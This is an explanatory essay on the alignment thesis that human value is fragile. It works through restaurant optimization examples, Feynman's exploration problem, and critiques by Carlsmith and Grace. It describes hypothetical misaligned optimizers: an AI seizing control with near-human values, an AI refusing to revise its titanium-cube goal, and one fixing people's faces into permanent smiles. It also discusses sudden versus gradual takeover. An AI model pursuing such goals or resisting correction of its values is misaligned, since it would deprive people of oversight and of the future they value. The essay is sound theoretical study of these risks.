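# Deleting one component of human values versus changing their weights slightly

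## What does it mean to say that human value is fragile?

The fragility of value is a thesis from the literature on AI alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues what people want. Its proponents usually conclude that if a powerful agent acts on values that almost match human values, the outcome can be nearly as bad as if the values did not match at all. Giving a very capable AI system acceptable goals would then take extreme precision. Critics grant that some small mismatches would be terrible, but doubt that the errors people actually make will be of that kind.

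*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent cares about the number of meals served and the satisfaction of the customers, and it has to trade one against the other because better ingredients mean fewer meals. A value function is a rule that scores possible outcomes by how good they are according to some agent's values. Its components are the things it counts in an outcome's favour, here meals and satisfaction, and a component's weight is how much it counts relative to the others. An optimizer is an agent that picks the outcome its own value function scores highest among those it can reach.

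For example, suppose the owner gives one point for each meal and 20 points for each point of average satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, and the budget allows four plans.

| Plan | Meals | Satisfaction | Owner's score | Score with satisfaction weighted 15 | Score with satisfaction left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Canteen | 150 | 4 | 230 | 210 | 150 |
| Bistro | 100 | 7 | 240 | 205 | 100 |
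| Tasting menu | 30 | 9 | 210 | 165 | 30 |

The owner wants the bistro. An agent that weights satisfaction at 15 instead of 20 opens the canteen, and an agent that ignores satisfaction serves soup. A perturbation is any change that turns the true value function into a slightly different one. The canteen agent's perturbation is a reweighting, which keeps every component but changes the weights slightly. The soup agent's is a deletion, which removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. This value function adds up its components, but Cross and colleagues allow any continuous rule under which more of one component is better when the others are held fixed.

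### The thesis of 2009 and its broader version

The thesis is named after *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then writing on the blog Overcoming Bias. He holds that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it inherits human "morals and metamorals" in detail and reliably. Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky includes them because a change in morals counts as an improvement only by some criterion, and he thinks that criterion exists only in human brains.

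Yudkowsky's essay describes a future that goes right as a galactic civilization of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, so he is not asking the future to resemble the present. If the inheritance of human values breaks, he expects something dull, and his usual example is an agent that values only paperclips and turns the universe into them.

The phrase covers two claims. The first concerns futures that inherit no human values. These values do not arise in every possible mind, so if nothing in the universe wants a worthwhile universe, nothing works to bring one about. The second concerns futures that inherit almost all human values, and this is the claim that "fragile" describes. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of several components of human value would leave the future worthless, and his first example is a mind with nearly the whole of human value but no boredom. "Not every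 single blow will shatter all value," he writes, but he claims that more than one possible blow would.

That claim is much weaker than the sentence about "almost nothing of worth", and Yudkowsky does not argue from one to the other in the essay. He says that the full defence relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts and that he will just state the conclusion.

Readers could easily take away a wider lesson, which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put into words in his January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. He wrote that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (the economist's term for a value function) tends to lead to valueless or horrible outcomes. He notes that a missing sense of boredom is a rather specific way of being slightly wrong. But he also quotes Yudkowsky's more general claim that if you begin to mutate an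 exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that an AI creates by following it "falls off rapidly".

Later that year, Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, restated the idea for any two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection differ slightly. An agent's values on reflection are the consistent values it would endorse after some idealized process of thinking them over. If someone optimizes the future very intensely for A's values, then by default that future will be quite low in value by B's. This could apply to two people, or to one person now and the same person ten years later. The restatement also makes intense optimization an explicit condition, a point on which Carlsmith finds the 2009 essay unclear, and it does not require that anything be missing from A's values.

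The words "by default" allow for exceptions, and Carlsmith gives several. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a universe optimized by an agent that wants as many as possible, but not vice versa. People who mainly want the future to be free of suffering would accept a universe of paperclips or rocks. And if agent A cares somewhat about how well things go by agent B's values, A's optimization may also promote those values.

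Carlsmith does not think anyone has yet shown when to expect human value to be fragile and when not. The case for fragility rests on vivid examples and on extremal Goodhart, the failure in which a proxy that tracks value in ordinary cases stops tracking it in the extreme cases an optimizer seeks out. He thinks neither is enough, in its current form, to settle the question.

### Measuring the loss

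A later wording lends itself to calculation. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), gives the thesis as the claim that the best available long-term outcome by a slightly wrong utility function is probably "roughly valueless" by the true one. Write *V* for the true value function and *W* for the perturbed one. Let *v* be the reachable outcome that *V* scores highest, and *w* the reachable outcome that *W* scores highest. Then

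Loss = *V*(*v*) − *V*(*w*)

Both terms of the loss use *V*. The perturbed function *W* only determines which outcome comes about, and its score for that outcome does not affect the loss. The loss cannot be negative, because no reachable outcome scores higher than *v* under *V*. It is zero whenever *W* also ranks *v* highest, whatever scores *W* gives the other outcomes. In the restaurant example, the loss is 240 − 230 = 10 points for the reweighting and 240 − 200 = 40 points for the deletion.

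Sometimes *W* has many best outcomes. The agent that wants at least one paperclip is indifferent among an enormous number of universes, and the loss depends on which one it chooses. Cross and colleagues therefore count a value function as catastrophic only if every way of optimizing it ends badly.

To measure the share of value that survives, we need a zero point as well as a unit. We set zero at an outcome with nothing of worth in it, which for the owner is a closed restaurant. The share that survives is then *V*(*w*) divided by *V*(*v*), which is 96% after the reweighting and 83% after the deletion. The share would be negative if the outcome were worse than a closed restaurant.

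In this report, a perturbation is catastrophic if it keeps less than a tenth of the attainable value. The tenth is a convention and doesn't come from the theory. Yudkowsky writes "almost nothing" and Carlsmith "quite low", and neither gives a number. Cross and colleagues use an adjustable threshold, η (eta), which can take any value from the lowest possible human value to just below the highest. They reserve the unqualified word "catastrophic" for value functions whose optimization drives human value to its minimum. Raising the threshold makes more changes count as catastrophic, so a claim about how many do means little until the threshold is fixed. Neither error in the restaurant example comes close to catastrophic by the one-tenth standard, even though one of the agents has lost one of its two components.

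### Fragile to what, and under what process?

On this definition, fragility measures how much the value of the outcome changes when the values guiding it change slightly. To say whether human value is fragile, we therefore have to specify which changes we mean and what process turns values into outcomes.

In the restaurant example, the same owner and the same four plans give a loss of 10 or of 40, depending on the perturbation. The loss depends as much on the optimization process. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer by its power, *k*. At *k* = 0, every outcome keeps the probability it had before the agent acted. As *k* grows, probability shifts towards outcomes that the agent's value function scores highly, and in the limit only the highest-scoring outcomes remain. One version, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome *x* by *e*^(*k* × *W*(*x*))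 and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

If the restaurant chooses among the four plans at random, with equal probability, the owner can expect 220 points. When the agent that ignores satisfaction acts with power 1, with scores measured in hundreds of points, the owner's expectation falls to 216. As that agent's power grows, the expectation falls towards 200, the soup's score. The owner ends up with 230 if the agent that weights satisfaction at 15 gains power in the same way. More optimization hurts the owner in one case and helps in the other, although both agents have the wrong values.

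The loss formula describes the limit of unbounded power, with a single optimizer in charge and nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith thinks that some degree of extremity is probably necessary for fragility, because agents with similar values who pursue them only mildly tend to behave alike. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, questions the usual assumption that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead become a large part of the world while people go on modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct them compared with how fast AI's influence grows. Two people can therefore agree on *V*, on *W* and on the distance between them, and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines the limit and the other imagines decades of repairs. Forecasting a large loss from the formula requires a further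 argument that the world will reach that limit.

### Some changes, most changes, likely changes

"Small changes are catastrophic" can mean at least three things even when the process is held fixed, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that human value is fragile can mean that some small change to it is catastrophic, which a single example is enough to prove. Yudkowsky's remark about single blows makes this kind of claim. So do the theorems of Cross and colleagues, who show that catastrophic value functions can pass strict tests of similarity to the human one. They acknowledge that their theorems prove such functions exist but don't show how often training would produce them, and they describe one of their constructions as "not particularly natural".

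It can also mean that most small changes are catastrophic, which depends on how the changes are counted. Yudkowsky's remark about the mutated specification suggests this reading, as does Carlsmith's "by default". But random edits to a text are very different from small adjustments to a set of weights, and the share that is catastrophic may differ between them. Cross and colleagues say that a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the agent's value function, which their model does not include. Grace's summary of the traditional argument concerns a share of futures rather than a share of value functions. Grace writes that if we get the description of what we want a little wrong, "most futures that fit our description will be worthless". But an optimizer takes only the future it ranks highest, so the number of worthless futures it ranks lower does not affect the outcome.

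The claim that human value is fragile can also mean that the changes we are likely to make are catastrophic. This is the version that bears on what to expect from AI, and whether it is true depends on how a system acquires its goals.

The restaurant example shows how much these can differ, if we ask about harmful errors instead of catastrophic ones. Suppose the agent's weight for satisfaction may be anything from 15 to 25, with every value equally likely. The agent chooses something other than the bistro only if the weight is below 16⅔, so just one error in six leaves the owner worse off. Whether the likely errors are harmful depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as how the agent learned the owner's values. An agent that learned them from till receipts, which record meals but not customers' opinions of them, would tend to set the weight for satisfaction too low, and might set it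 below 16⅔ nearly every time. An agent that learned from customer reviews might never set it that low.

Grace also doubts the claim about likely changes, though she perhaps objects more to the assumption of a sudden takeover. She accepts that values learned from data would not match human values exactly, but guesses that they would preserve much more than a description written by a person. Yudkowsky has also moved away from the claim, but because he expects larger errors. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not rely heavily on the old thesis because current technology is too poor to produce values that close to ours. He expects systems to get some terms of the value function roughly right on the cases they trained on, but to favour outcomes elsewhere that are far from anything their makers hoped for.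 On that view, pessimism about AI could be justified even if every version of the fragility thesis were false.

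## What do the examples of missing boredom, consciousness and contact with reality show?

One convincing example would prove that some small change to human values is catastrophic, and Yudkowsky offers three thought experiments in *Value is Fragile*. In each, he describes what a mind with nearly all human values, but missing one thing, would build if it controlled the future. He says little about why the results would be worthless, because he expects readers to see it. The examples could therefore fail because the mind might not act as he describes, or because people might reasonably find more value in the future it makes than he does.

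### Three minds with one thing missing

The best-known example is a mind without boredom, by which Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. The mind keeps almost all other human values and seeks the outcome that scores highest on them. If one experience scores higher than all the others, and the millionth repetition counts as much as the first, the best plan is to spend every resource on repeating that experience. So the mind replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time, throughout the region of space it could ever reach. A person would object that all this has happened before, but the mind no longer has the value behind that objection.

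Human boredom is selective. Nobody tires of breathing, and a good future could contain a lot of that kind of repetition. But someone who has played one level of a video game a thousand times won't find it new just because the colours have changed slightly. The missing component is therefore closer to a desire for experiences we can still learn from than to a general preference for variety.

Yudkowsky's next mind has an almost complete account of which feelings people most enjoy, but it lacks their "external referents", the real things that the feelings are supposed to be about. A person who enjoys having helped a friend also wants the friend to be better off. An optimizer that scores only the feeling can produce it directly and has no reason to involve the friend. The mind feels that it has made an important discovery or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. Yudkowsky says it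 has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives users any experience they want while their bodies float in a tank.

This mind also enjoys the feeling of novelty. Yudkowsky thinks its future would still be boring and repetitive, because it would feel that it was encountering incredible novelty without encountering any. If an experience already makes everything feel new, the mind gains nothing by making the next one different, so it could repeat the same state forever and feel surprised every time.

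Yudkowsky describes missing contact with reality as leaving out one dimension of value, and adds that a mind that pursued both the feelings and the things they are about would make a good future. But this one omission changes what it means to value discovery, love, friendship and novelty, all at once. We could count it as removing one component or damaging many, depending on how we list the components. This gives some support to Grace's complaint that examples like these are a peculiar sort of small error.

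Yudkowsky's remaining example reverses the previous one. The mind has every human value except the valuing of subjective experience, so it wants real discoveries but doesn't care whether anyone enjoys them. It isn't opposed to consciousness, but if discoveries take fewer resources without anyone conscious, an optimizer with finite resources will make them that way. The result is a machine that makes genuine discoveries in a universe where no one enjoys them. Yudkowsky calls this worthless because, in his view, a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

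He is less sure that this could happen, and admits that consciousness still confuses him. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that the chess program Stockfish plays better than the best humans without being happy or sad. This is decent evidence that chess doesn't require feelings, but much weaker evidence about a system that does everything people value. It is also hard to say what "every value except experience" leaves for the optimizer to pursue, because many human values, such as comfort for people in pain, are about experiences.

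### Why an agent without boredom would stop exploring

One objection to the boredom example is that any capable mind would avoid repetition, because it has to try new things to find better methods, do science or build spacecraft. On this view, boredom is useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent system would acquire it without anyone building it in.

Yudkowsky anticipates this objection. His reply depends on the difference between valuing something instrumentally, as a means to something else, and valuing it terminally, for its own sake. Evolution presumably gave people a dislike of repetition because exploring helped their ancestors, but people now want a steady trickle of novelty whether or not it helps them. An agent without that terminal value explores only while exploring serves its other goals, and then keeps using the best option it has found.

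Decision theorists call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Time spent trying something new can't be spent on the best thing found so far. The physicist Richard Feynman solved a version of this problem in the 1970s, when a friend at a Thai restaurant couldn't decide between his favourite dish and something new. Feynman never published his solution, but Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) reconstructed the problem from his handwritten notes and proved that his answer was optimal, in *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*.

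In the simplest version, each dish has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a single taste reveals it exactly. The diner has *n* meals left and wants the highest total quality. Suppose the best dish so far has quality *b*. Ordering it for every remaining meal gives

*n* × *b*

The alternative is to try one new dish and then stay with whichever of the two is better. The new dish has an average quality of ½, and the better of the two averages (1 + *b*²)/2, so this plan gives

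½ + (*n* − 1) × (1 + *b*²)/2

The two plans are equally good when

*b* = √*n* / (√*n* + 1)

Feynman's threshold is ⅔ with four meals left, so a diner who has found a dish of quality 0.7 should order it for all four. With 100 meals left, the threshold is about 0.91, so the same diner should keep looking.

The threshold also determines how long the search takes. With 100 meals left, a new dish has about one chance in 11 of beating the threshold. The threshold drops a little with each meal, which shortens the search slightly, and on average the diner tries ten dishes before settling. For large *n* the average is close to √*n*.

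| Meals left at the start | Quality needed to settle at the start | Average number of dishes tried | Share of meals spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A longer future makes the diner pickier, so the number of dishes tried goes up, but much more slowly than the number of meals. A diner with a million meals ahead spends, on average, 99.9% of them eating the same dish.

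In Scientific American's *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner*, Christian says that the problem doesn't take boredom into account. A real diner might order their favourite on every other visit and try other dishes in between. Leaving out boredom is a defect in a model of people, but it makes the problem a good model of the mind Yudkowsky describes, which cares about the quality of an experience and not about whether it has had that experience before.

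Real people behave a little differently from the ideal diner. Christian and colleagues asked 2,520 participants to choose restaurants in an imaginary city for 7, 14 or 28 nights and gave them points for quality. Participants lowered their standards by a roughly constant amount each night instead of following Feynman's curve. They also explored more in the first few nights than this rule predicts, even when they had found a very good restaurant.

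That could reflect a taste for novelty for its own sake. Christian gives a more mundane explanation in Nautilus' *Solving Feynman's Formula for Eating Well*. Psychologists have a history of misleading participants, so someone who scores 99 out of 100 on the first night may suspect that the scale goes higher than they were told. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument on a larger scale. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It spends its first million years using up one of its billion galaxies to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. When the expected gain from further improvement is infinitesimal, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. They don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake.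 The example shows that a mind can explore more thoroughly than any human and still end in permanent repetition.

Such a mind would also not stagnate technologically, because while using up the first galaxy it would have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of helping it.

A more careful version of the objection concerns information whose usefulness nobody can foresee. Someone digs up an odd patch of ground out of pure curiosity and finds treasure. It seems that an agent that calculates what each inquiry is worth would walk past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can notice, from past cases, that looking into oddities sometimes pays, and adopt a policy of doing so. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, and investigate discoloured ground only when that is cheap. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but the third person is

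 missing from the story: a rival who keeps changing the ground while the other two search it.

In Feynman's problem, dishes never get worse and nobody invents better ones. But if rival minds keep transforming the environment, what an agent has learned loses its value and exploring remains useful. Competing agents might therefore explore indefinitely, but they would explore whatever helps them win, which need not include anything that people enjoy. For example, a mining machine that has to outdo its competitors will look for new seams when one is exhausted, but it will never get bored of digging.

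Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for exploring might come to value exploring for its own sake, much as people did. But they expect this drive to differ from the human one, and think the AI might well replace it with something more efficient. Exploring as a means to an end is therefore not the same as human boredom, and the objection fails as a general rule about capable minds, though what any particular mind would value remains open.

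### Would a repetitive future be worthless?

Some people would accept the futures that Yudkowsky finds worthless. Carlsmith reports that several of his friends endorse repeating the best experience over and over, or living in experience machines, though he says his social circles are unusual. Hedonists, who hold that pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself, have a principled reason to agree. If a person values variety only for the pleasure it brings, deleting boredom leaves their values unchanged, so nothing is lost.

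A defender of the example can say that these people are mistaken about their own values and would come to value variety and contact with reality if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith allows that this might happen but calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If his friends still held their view after reflecting, their ideal future would look to Yudkowsky much like a universe of paperclips.

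Accepting repetition doesn't make a hedonist's values safe, however. Carlsmith asks what would stop hedonists from splitting into many camps with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure. Each camp would fill the universe with its own version and might see little worth in the others'. A small change in the definition of pleasure, rather than the loss of boredom, would then threaten a hedonist's values.

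Philosophers have argued about repetition for much longer in discussions of immortality. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold and refuses to go on living. Williams concludes that an endless life would become tedious for anyone whose character stayed the same. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer replies that some pleasures, such as good food and music, stay enjoyable if a person spaces them well.

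Neither argument settles the case of a mind that can't be bored. Čapek's heroine suffers from boredom, which Yudkowsky's mind could not feel. Fischer's repeatable pleasures need other activities in between, so they don't show that a single experience on a loop would be worthwhile. But Williams also suggests that boredom can be close to a perception of how poor one's relation to one's surroundings has become. On that view, removing boredom would leave the relation just as poor and stop the mind from noticing.

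Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes being bored, which is a feeling, from being boring, which is a property of an activity or a life. Advanced technology could presumably abolish the feeling, but an activity or a life might still be boring when nobody feels bored. Yudkowsky's example requires being boring to be bad enough to cancel nearly everything else.

That is a much stronger claim than that variety is better than repetition. Someone could be offered a choice between the repeated experience for certain and a gamble with a one in ten chance of the best possible future and a nine in ten chance of an empty universe. If they judge gambles by expected value, the repetitive future is catastrophic by the one-tenth standard only if the gamble is better. Many people who would be sorry to see the universe filled with one wonderful moment might still prefer it to a 90% chance of nothing.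 They would agree with Yudkowsky that the future had lost something important, but not that the loss was catastrophic.

A person may object to some of the three examples and not others. A hedonist has no objection to the repeated experience or the experience machine, but sees no value in a universe without consciousness, because it contains no pleasure. Carlsmith also knows people who doubt that consciousness is so closely tied to moral importance, a view he describes as more fringe. They might be less troubled by the unconscious discoverer but could still object to the repeated experience. So nearly everyone may consider some single loss catastrophic, even if they disagree about which one.

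### What the examples assume

Yudkowsky's minds can carry out their plans on an enormous scale, where a missing component can do far more damage than it would on a small one. Suppose that a dish has value only the first time the diner eats it. The best plan is then to order something new at every meal. A diner who ignores novelty and follows Feynman's rule gets value only from the meals spent exploring. That is 32% of the attainable value over ten meals and 1% over 10,000 (last column of the table).

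The examples also depend on the missing component being essential, meaning that an outcome without it is nearly worthless however much it has of the others. Suppose instead that a repeated dish keeps its full value and a new one gets a bonus of 0.6. Ordering something new at every meal is still the best plan, with an average value of 1.1 per meal. But a diner who ignores novelty soon settles on a dish of quality close to 1, and over 10,000 meals keeps about nine-tenths of the attainable value. This diner has lost the taste for novelty as completely as the earlier one, and the two cases differ only in how the original values combined novelty with quality.

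Finally, the mind's remaining values must not bring the missing thing back. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. A mind without boredom still has almost all human values, including learning and discovery. If it values adding to what is already known, it has to keep finding new things, which restores a good deal of variety even without boredom. The loop survives only if the mind counts a discovery as real whenever it is new to the person making it, so that it can wipe that person's memory and have them make the same discovery again.

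Yudkowsky considers whether the mind could recover more directly, by noticing that its values are wrong and rewriting them. In reply, he and Soares give the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The AI can foresee that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad and would never want to change back. It still declines, because it judges the change by its current values, and the change would mean fewer cubes. A mind without boredom could decline to add boredom for the same reason.

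But the cube-maker never had human values, while the mind in the example keeps nearly all of them, including metamorals, its standards for revising its values. Some people who thought they had lost the capacity for boredom might want it back, just as people who notice they have become callous sometimes try to change. A mind with the same standards might do so too. The loop would last only if those standards didn't favour restoring boredom or the mind didn't act on them. Yudkowsky's warning that there would be "nothing left to want to bring it back" fits the maker of titanium cubes better than a mind that has lost only its boredom.

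## What counts as a small change to a set of values?

In 2019, Grace pointed out that in all the standard examples of fragile value, someone tries to write down what is good, much as a philosopher analyses a concept, and forgets to include something like boredom or consciousness. Leaving out a whole component is only one way of being slightly wrong. Grace also thinks the imagined writer puts in very little effort. If a hundred people spent a hundred years on a detailed description, she could imagine it coming out pretty close, though she admits she doesn't have a good sense of how far off it would be.

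Carlsmith notes that the argument from extremal Goodhart, as he states it, has no obvious limit on which differences in values it covers, and this leads to absurd results. Reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion may slightly change someone's values. If the argument covers changes that small, the person's earlier self should expect almost nothing of value from a future that the later self optimizes. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks avoiding it requires a more complicated argument or a further empirical claim, such as that people's values converge when they reflect.

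The argument lacks a perturbation model, which is an account of what changes are possible, how to measure their size and how likely each one is. Writers on fragility have used at least six such models, usually without naming them. We can leave the likelihoods until later, because nobody can assign them before specifying the possible changes.

### Changing the components or their weights

Deletion removes one component from a list of values, so the size of a change is the number of components removed. Yudkowsky gives his own shortlist in *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days before *Value is Fragile*. He calls listing the most important human qualities a fool's errand, but picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. This is weaker than claiming the future would be worthless, since "most" could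 mean 60%. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities. Such aliens could lack many other human values, so he evidently doesn't think every component is essential.

The size of a deletion depends on how we write the list of values. Removing novelty takes one deletion if it is a single item, but three if the list has separate items for new places, new ideas and new people.

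Reweighting treats a value function as a set of numbers, one for each component, and any of them can change by any amount. In the restaurant example, the agent that opened a canteen gave satisfaction a weight of 15 instead of 20, a change of 5, or 25%. The percentage is more informative because it doesn't depend on the rating scale. If the owner had rated satisfaction out of 100 instead of 10, the correct weight would have been 2, and the same error would have been a change of 0.5, which is still 25%.

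Percentages can also mislead, because only the ratios between weights affect what an agent does. An agent that gives 2 points for each meal and 40 for each point of satisfaction has doubled both of the owner's weights but makes the same choices. We can avoid this by rescaling the weights before comparing them, for example so that one meal always counts for one point.

Deletion is also a change of weight, from 20 to 0, so there are many cases between it and a slight reweighting. In a later version of the boredom example, Yudkowsky describes an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for boredom. He thinks these aliens might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. This is an intermediate case because the aliens still have some boredom but much less than humans, and the change is small only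 in the number of components it affects.

Suppose a value function has 100 components, each with a weight of 1. One agent deletes a single component. Another keeps them all but has half the weights 10% too high and half 10% too low. Which agent is closer to the true values depends on how we add up the changes.

| Measure of size | One component deleted | Every weight wrong by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any single weight | 1 | 0.1 |
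| Straight-line distance (square root of the sum of squared changes) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all the changes | 1 | 10 |

All three are ordinary ways to measure distance. The deletion is ten times as large as the reweighting by one measure, the same size by another, and a tenth as large by the third. People may disagree about whether a deletion is a small change only because they are using different measures.

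### Moving the boundary of a concept

An agent can give every component the right weight and still be wrong about what counts as an instance of one of them. In 2001, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that developers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, defends his earlier objection that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by such faces.

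Yudkowsky answers with a small invented dataset. A machine learns from eleven examples, of which three are smiles and the rest are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. It must then classify eleven new items, including galaxies, tiny factories and two molecular smiley faces. Two possible rules classify every training example the same way and differ only on the molecular faces, which one of them counts as smiles. The training data can't determine which rule the machine adopts, because that depends on how it generalizes.

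This answers part of Hibbard's reply. A superintelligence could see that a molecular smiley face differs from a human face and still count both as smiles. Hibbard finds it obvious that the molecular face isn't a smile, but Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard knows he doesn't want the machine to make it. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting works of art, would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint.

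The possible changes here are all the ways of sorting things into those that count and those that don't, and there are an enormous number of them. Black-and-white images 256 pixels on each side have 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65,536 different images, and each could fall on either side of the boundary. We can measure the distance between two boundaries by the share of cases on which they disagree, but we first have to choose the cases. Yudkowsky's two rules might agree on every ordinary photograph of people and still disagree often about the things a superintelligence could build. An optimizer will choose molecular faces if those are the easiest way to produce smiles.

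Hibbard's proposal also makes the larger error of treating smiles as happiness. Suppose the machine learned exactly which human expressions people call smiles. Yudkowsky expects it would seem to work while it was weak, since it could only get smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

Some misplaced boundaries are less dramatic. Carlsmith imagines an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. He finds it much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimize before it behaved very differently from one with the right concepts.

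### Editing a written specification

In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky discusses mutating a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. This treats values as a text, so the size of a change is the number of bytes edited. Each byte can be replaced with 255 others, so 255,000 texts differ from the original in exactly one byte.

The effect of an edit depends on the language used to specify the values. If someone wrote them as a computer program, changing a letter in a comment would do nothing, while changing a digit in a formula could alter a weight by a factor of nine. In a different programming language, the same change to the values might take many more bytes.

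Yudkowsky has also compared values to a telephone number. He says that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't give 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of his ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to him. There are 90 numbers that differ from his in exactly one digit, and their owners are no more like him than anyone else.

One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that values may be more like a phone book. Someone who loses one number out of ten can still call the other nine people. The two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions because the digits of a telephone number are useful only together, while the entries in a phone book are useful separately. To know which comparison fits, we would have to know how the components of human value combine, so the telephone number illustrates the fragility thesis but is not evidence for it.

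Another reader asked whether a best friend's values would be a 90% match or a 99.9% match, and was fairly confident that a superintelligent version of the friend would produce a good outcome. We can't answer the question until we choose a way to measure the match.

LessWrong's wiki page *Complexity of value* mixes two of these models, deletion and replacement. It defines value as fragile if leaving out a small share of the rules behind human values could produce results that most people today would find unacceptable. Its examples are the telephone number and a future without novelty. Losing novelty is a deletion, but misdialling replaces one digit with another. "Unacceptable" is also a weaker condition than "worthless", since many people might find a future unacceptable even if it kept half of the attainable value.

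### Reversing a sign

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an even shorter edit, which is to put a minus sign in front of the whole value function. This is essentially a one-bit change, but the optimizer then seeks the outcome that scored lowest under the original function. The possible changes are the patterns of plus and minus signs, and the size of a change is the number of signs reversed. An error could affect the whole function or a single component.

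An agent with someone's whole value function reversed will choose the worst outcome it can reach, so the harm depends on its options. In the restaurant example, such an agent would choose soup, because 200 is the lowest score available. The owner would lose only 40 points, since all four plans are fairly good. If the agent could also close the restaurant, it would do that, and the score would be zero. If it could make the customers ill, the result might be even worse.

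*Formalizing the fragility of values* contrasts this with cases where small changes have small effects. If the parameters of a value function behave like coordinates on a smooth bowl, and the optimizer finds the lowest point, then moving the bowl slightly moves that point only slightly. The document states the belief that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximations to human values likely to end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe, and that another such fraction would lead to a good outcome.

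### Changing the data or the parameters

Developers choose a neural network's training data, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. They don't write down a definition of happiness or a weight for each value. We can therefore measure the size of a change by the number of training examples replaced, or by the distance between the old parameters and the new ones.

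Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may or may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They used 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

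Suppose every photograph had been taken in the same weather. The new dataset would have had the same number of photographs, the same labels and the same scenes, so it would have been very similar to the old one by most measures. But the network could no longer have used the weather to predict the labels.

The distance between two networks' parameters can also be a poor measure of how differently they behave. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many parameters but leaves every output the same. A much smaller change to other parameters might alter the outputs a great deal.

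Unlike the others, this model describes where errors come from. A change in the data could delete a component, alter its weight or move its boundary, and we can't tell which happened just from knowing that the change was small.

### When the measures disagree

We can write the restaurant owner's value function as a short text, "meals + 20 × satisfaction", and compare several changes to it.

| New text | Characters changed | Change in the weight for satisfaction | Plan chosen | Owner's loss |
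|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × satisfaction + meals | Nearly all | 0 | Bistro | 0 |
| meals + 19 × satisfaction | 2 | −1 | Bistro | 0 |
| meals + 15 × satisfaction | 2 | −5 | Canteen | 10 |
| meals + 200 × satisfaction | 1 | +180 | Tasting menu | 30 |
| meals + 0 × satisfaction | 1 | −20 | Soup | 40 |
| meals − 20 × satisfaction | 1 | −40 | Soup | 40 |

Neither the amount of text changed nor the size of the change in weight predicts the loss. Rewriting nearly the whole text causes no loss, while deleting the "2" from "20" loses the owner 40 points. Increasing the weight by 180 causes a smaller loss than reducing it by 20.

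A different measure avoids this problem by comparing scores instead of texts or weights. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest gap between the scores that the true function *V* and the perturbed function *W* give to any reachable outcome. The optimizer picks *w*, its own favourite, over *v*, the truly best outcome. At worst, *W* overrates *w* by ε and underrates *v* by ε, so

*V*(*v*) − *V*(*w*) ≤ 2ε

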